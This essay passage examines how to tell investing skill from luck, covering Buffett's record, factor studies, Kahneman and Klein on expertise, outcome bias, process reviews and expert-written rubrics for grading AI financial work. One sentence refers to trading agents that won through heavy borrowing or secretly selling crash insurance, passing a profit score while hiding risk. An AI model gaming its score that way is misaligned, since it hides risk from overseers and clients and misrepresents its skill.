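The hotel chain's managers could agree that the cleaning fee had raised profit and still disagree about the model that added it. One might think the model was a good judge of what guests will pay, while another might think it had only found a way to trap them. Warren Buffett built Berkshire Hathaway into one of the world's most valuable companies by buying shares and whole businesses. Investors agree on how much money he made, but they have argued for decades about what it shows about his judgement.

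### Coin-flippers from one village

In May 1984 Columbia University held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of *Security Analysis*, a textbook by Benjamin Graham and David Dodd, who had both taught Warren Buffett there. Michael Jensen, a finance professor at the University of Rochester, argued that investors with excellent records might simply be lucky, because if enough people flip coins, someone will get a long run of heads. The Reformed Broker's *That time Buffett smashed the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2014) notes that no copy of Jensen's speech seems to survive online, so it fills in the details.

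An article published by Columbia Business School records Buffett's side of the argument. He accepted that if 225 million Americans called a coin flip every morning and the losers dropped out, about 215 people would have called 20 flips in a row correctly by luck. But if the contestants were orangutans and 40 of the 215 winners came from one zoo in Omaha, he argued, people would look for a cause at the zoo, such as what the animals were fed. If the zoo held one in a thousand of the orangutans, luck would give it only about one winner in every five contests.

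In Buffett's argument, the zoo stood for Graham's method of buying shares for much less than the underlying business is worth. He presented the records of seven investors or partnerships, including his own, and two pension funds that he had steered towards the method. He said that he had picked out these investors years earlier, and that they owned almost none of the same shares, so they weren't all copying one lucky leader.

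Some of these records are far too good to be luck. Walter Schloss's partnership beat the S&P 500 by an average of 13 percentage points a year from 1956 to 1983, before his fees. The t-statistic for that margin is about 5.2, and luck alone would produce one that high in roughly one record in 100,000. Schloss was one of only four junior employees at Graham's firm, so Buffett didn't find him by searching through thousands of managers. However, Buffett could trace the records of only three of the four.

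The clearest case of a winner named in advance is Bill Ruane. When Buffett closed his own partnership, he recommended only Ruane to his partners and said that beating the index by four points a year would be a solid result. Ruane's Sequoia Fund returned 17.2% a year up to early 1984, compared with 10.0% for the index. But it trailed the index every year from 1970 to 1973, so an impatient client would have left. Over the 13 full years to 1983, the t-statistic for its excess return over the index is only about 1.7.

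The records are also less independent than they look. Schloss and Ruane held different shares, but the yearly margins by which they beat or trailed the index from 1971 to 1983 had a correlation of about 0.6. If every pair of the nine records had that correlation, together they would carry about as much information as one and a half independent records. Schloss's record is strong evidence even without the others, but the correlation suggests that both men earned much of their profit from the type of share they bought, as well as from their choice of individual companies.

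### What Buffett's returns consist of

In *Buffett's Alpha*, Frazzini, Kabiller and Pedersen (2018) tested this idea on Buffett. They consider his list weak evidence because deciding after the fact which successful investors belong to a school may bias the sample. Instead, they studied Berkshire's shares from October 1976 to March 2017. The shares returned 18.6% a year more than government bills, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.79, compared with 0.49 for the US market.

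Berkshire's ratio measured against the market was 0.64, the highest of the 1,111 US shares with at least 40 years of history. Jensen could have attributed this to luck, since some share has to come first. By the formula for the best of many tries, the luckiest of 1,111 unrelated shares would reach about 0.65 if each had the group's median ratio of 0.13. But luck is a poor explanation for two excellent records in separate periods. Buffett's earlier partnership had beaten the Dow Jones index in all 13 years from 1957 to 1969, with a t-statistic of about 6, so an investor didn't need hindsight to choose him in 1976.

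Frazzini and colleagues then compared Berkshire's returns with those of simple portfolios that anyone could build by following a rule. One buys cheap shares and bets against expensive ones. Others buy safe shares and bet against risky ones, or buy shares in high-quality companies (profitable, stable and growing ones) and bet against poor ones. Berkshire's alpha is the return that the best-matching mix of these portfolios can't explain. The table shows the alpha that remains as the comparison includes more portfolios, with t-statistics in brackets.

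| Returns compared with | Alpha of Berkshire's own shares | Alpha of the public companies' shares it held |
|---|---|---|
| The market | 13.4% (4.0) | 5.8% (3.1) |
| The above, plus size, cheapness and recent price rises | 11.0% (3.3) | 4.5% (2.5) |
| The above, plus safety | 8.5% (2.6) | 3.0% (1.6) |
| The above, plus quality | 5.4% (1.6) | 0.3% (0.2) |

Berkshire also increased its returns by borrowing. It held about $1.70 of assets for every dollar of its shareholders' money. Much of the other 70 cents came from insurance customers, who pay premiums long before they make claims. This money cost Berkshire an average of 1.7% a year, about three percentage points less than the US government paid on Treasury bills. Borrowing alone doesn't explain Berkshire's returns, since the whole market with the same borrowing would have returned only 12.7 percentage points a year more than Treasury bills.

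The paper concludes that Buffett's returns were "neither luck nor magic" but a reward for borrowing to own cheap, safe, high-quality shares. This strategy explains nearly all the alpha of Berkshire's publicly traded holdings, but less of the alpha of Berkshire's own stock. The remaining 5.4% a year is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but if real, it would have multiplied an investor's money about eightfold over the period. All three researchers are principals at the investment firm AQR. Two of them, Frazzini and Pedersen, helped to develop the safety and quality comparisons, using market history that overlaps with Buffett's career.

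Whether this recipe shows that Buffett lacked skill or describes the skill he had depends on the investor's point of view. An investor in 1976 couldn't have bought the recipe, because researchers published its safety and quality parts only decades later. Buffett had to work it out, find cheap borrowing and stick with it through bad periods. Between June 1998 and February 2000, Berkshire lost 44% of its market value while the market gained 32%. Many fund managers would have lost their clients after results like that. Frazzini and colleagues therefore say that explaining his returns in hindsight doesn't diminish the achievement.

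An investor today can follow much of the recipe with cheap funds, and should pay a manager only for what remains in the last row of the table. The two investors accept the same profit figures but choose different benchmarks, as the joint hypothesis problem allows. A language model was probably trained on the papers, so if it buys cheap, safe shares, that is much weaker evidence of its judgement than the same purchases were of Buffett's in 1976.

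### Where experience produces skill

An employer who can't settle the matter from returns can ask whether the job is one that people get better at with practice. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career finding errors in expert judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree, but in 2009 Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

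- The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues about what will happen.
- The expert must have had a good opportunity to learn those clues, through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

Nurses who care for premature babies meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but better moves reliably improve the odds.

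Kahneman and Klein put predicting share prices close to the other extreme, because the price would already reflect any reliable clue in public information. They don't assess shop managers, chief executives or market makers, who are traders that offer all day to buy something at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. But the same two conditions suggest how far to trust each of them.

| Job | Are there regular patterns to learn? | How soon does clear feedback arrive? |
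|---|---|---|
| Market maker | Yes, in the flow of orders, though they can change | Seconds to days |
| Stock picker | Few that prices don't already reflect | Months to years, mixed with luck |
| Shop manager | Yes, by weekday, season and weather | Days for stock and staffing, longer for customer loyalty |
| Chief executive | Some in daily operations, few in large one-off decisions | Weeks for operations, years for strategy |

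The market maker's profit is also the best evidence of skill. If the average gain on a trade is 2% of the standard deviation, 10,000 independent trades give an expected t-statistic of 2. A busy market maker may complete that many within days, while a chief executive might make five large acquisitions in a career.

Most jobs mix tasks that meet the conditions with tasks that don't. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and suggest that a financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but not whether its shares are underpriced. A chief executive may quickly notice that a factory's weekly report looks wrong but have no special ability to choose which rival to buy. People can't tell from their confidence where their expertise ends, because a wrong intuition can feel just like a correct one.

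People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true. A chief executive who assigns the best staff to a favourite project may likewise help cause the success they predicted. A trader who sells insurance against market crashes gets encouraging results almost every month until a crash happens.

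Buffett's record may be compatible with the claim that share prices are almost unpredictable. Kahneman and Klein accept that an environment may contain weak patterns, which a formula can exploit better than a person because it applies them consistently. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared expert judgements with mechanical ones. The mechanical judgements were better in 63 studies, about as good in 65 and worse in eight. If Frazzini and colleagues are right, Buffett's advantage came partly from applying a few weak patterns consistently for decades, as a formula would.

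### Judging a decision by its result

People tend to judge a decision partly by its result, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) showed this in five experiments with students. In one, 40 students read about a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and rated the quality of his thinking from −30 to +30. They knew the odds, and the researchers told them that the man had no other relevant information.

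The students gave his thinking an average rating of 7.5 when he gambled and won, but −6.5 when he made the same choice and lost. Even results he never experienced affected their ratings. If he took the $200, they rated his thinking at 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

In another experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for them both. A red card won $20 and a black card won nothing. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. The classmate made two choices, and the students then said whether they would let the classmate choose again. After two wins, 18 students became more willing and one less. After two losses, five became more willing and 20 less.

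For some of the students, the losing classmate had chosen better. That classmate drew a black card from the mystery deck, which suggested that it contained more black cards, and sensibly switched to the ordinary deck. The winning classmate drew a red card from the mystery deck, which was a reason to stay, but switched anyway.

Most students said that results shouldn't affect their ratings, but results affected them anyway. In a later replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues asked 692 people about a decision to have heart surgery with an 8% risk of death. Each person read one version of the story, in which the operation either succeeded or failed. The average ratings of the two versions differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the patient or the doctor had decided. Among people who said that the result shouldn't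 count, the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations.

Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be a useful clue to the quality of a decision when the person judging doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, as with a client who sees only a fund's returns. Outcome bias matters most when someone can assess the full reasoning and also knows how the trade turned out. Two partners at an investment firm may read the same memo and disagree about its quality because one read it before the shares doubled and the other afterwards.

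### What a process check examines

The usual remedy is to judge how someone reached a decision, preferably before anyone knows the result. Suppose Marta, an analyst, wants her $100 million fund to buy $3 million of shares in a bakery chain. She thinks its new shops are doing better than other investors realise, and she gives a 70% chance that sales will grow by more than 4% next quarter. A reviewer can check four things:

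- **Evidence:** Do the company's accounts contain the figures she cites, and do they support her claim about the new shops?
- **Size:** Is $3 million a sensible stake for someone who is 70% sure about sales and less sure about the share price?
- **Risk limits:** If the shares halve, the fund loses 1.5%. Would its other holdings fall for the same reason?
- **Reasons written beforehand:** Does a dated note say what she expects and what would change her mind?

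The note helps separate luck from judgement. If a rival makes a takeover bid and the shares jump by 40%, Marta's profit will look excellent. But if sales also fell that quarter, the note will show that she was wrong about the company. Without it, she might come to believe that she had expected a bid.

Klein's "premortem" adds another check. Before a team commits to a plan, its members imagine that the plan has ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. The leader reads out a reason first, and then everyone else does. Treating the failure as a fact makes the plan easier to criticise, and the exercise encourages people to mention doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves.

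A computer can do part of this work by confirming that Marta wrote the note before the trade and that the stake is within the fund's limits. These checks would have exposed the heavily borrowed accounts in Alpha Arena and the mimic who secretly insures others against a crash. Deciding whether the evidence supports the conclusion takes judgement, and Sun and colleagues used a second language model to do this when they trained Trade-R1.

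### Who judges the judges?

Process checks therefore bring back the expert opinion that a money score was supposed to replace, and experts can disagree about the process as much as about the result. In 1973, according to Buffett, the market valued the whole Washington Post Company at $80 million, although its newspapers and television stations could have been sold that day for at least $400 million. He considered the shares very safe. If their price had then halved, their beta would have risen, and a reviewer who measured risk by beta would have called them riskier, while Buffett thought they would have been even safer.

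A process check can also fail skilled people who can't explain their judgements. The nurses who recognised infections could not at first say how they did it. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found clues that weren't yet in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A reviewer relying on a textbook might have marked the nurses down for the observations that made them good. Silver and Sutton's worry that expert grading can hold a model back applies here too.

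One reply is to score the judgement by breaking it into many small forecasts. Marta's 70% forecast will be right or wrong within a few months, whatever happens to the share price. If she makes 15 such forecasts a week, she will have about 750 after 50 weeks, roughly enough to tell correct forecasts of 60% from constant forecasts of 50%. It takes much longer if her forecasts depend on one another, as they would if they were all about bakeries.

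The reviewers can be scored in the same way. Before each trade, a reviewer could state the chance that Marta's sales forecast will come true, and the firm could later check whether the plans the reviewer trusted did better. Some reviewers would fail, as did the judges of the Nigerian business plans, whose scores did not correlate with the businesses' later results. Kahneman and Klein also cite Philip Tetlock's study of long-term political forecasts, in which experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

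Forecast scores make experts accountable for many of their judgements, but they answer the objection only in part. A reviewer may be excellent at predicting next quarter's sales but know little about whether a share is cheap, or whether a merger will look wise in ten years. The choice of questions also matters, because an analyst who chooses her own can pick easy ones. A firm can ask everyone the same questions, but it still needs an expert to decide which ones matter.

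### What AI developers pay for

AI developers still pay for expert judgement on financial work. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers for a project called Mercury. OpenAI paid them $150 an hour to write tasks and build financial models for deals such as restructurings and share offerings. In 2026 recruiters were still looking for financial advisers to audit AI models' work.

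Experts often also write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. For a takeover model, a rubric might award points for using the right number of shares, making the balance sheet balance and stating the assumed tax rate. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, released a benchmark called APEX-Agents in January 2026. It has 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Professionals wrote the tasks and rubrics, and a language model marks the answers.

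OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, relies on experts to grade work too. It covers 44 occupations, including financial analysts and personal financial advisers, and the professionals who wrote its tasks averaged 14 years' experience. Other professionals from the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. Human graders agreed with one another about 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them about 66%. A single verdict is therefore noisy, but developers can collect hundreds in much less time than a fund needs to build a track record.

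These purchases show that developers find expert judgement worth paying for when no program can recognise good work. But developers could be choosing it for its cost and speed, so the purchases don't show that models can't learn from profit. Suppose a former banker spends six hours on a task and its rubric, at $150 an hour. If a model attempts the task 10,000 times during training, the expert's work costs nine cents an attempt, and an automated grader can mark each one within seconds. It may take several years to find out whether a real takeover made money, and the takeover provides only one result. A developer would therefore have good reason to prefer the rubric even if profit measured skill perfectly.

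Much of this work isn't meant to produce a profit directly. A junior banker's spreadsheet can be accurate and clear even if the deal it describes goes badly. Rubrics suit this work well because an experienced banker can recognise a missing tax rate without being able to predict which deals will succeed.

A high score on a rubric written by bankers shows that a model produces work that bankers approve of, but not that its advice would make clients richer. To test whether the bankers' standards also improve judgement, a developer could train one copy of a model on their rubrics and leave another untrained on them. Both copies could then forecast the same several hundred company results, none of which had been announced when training ended.
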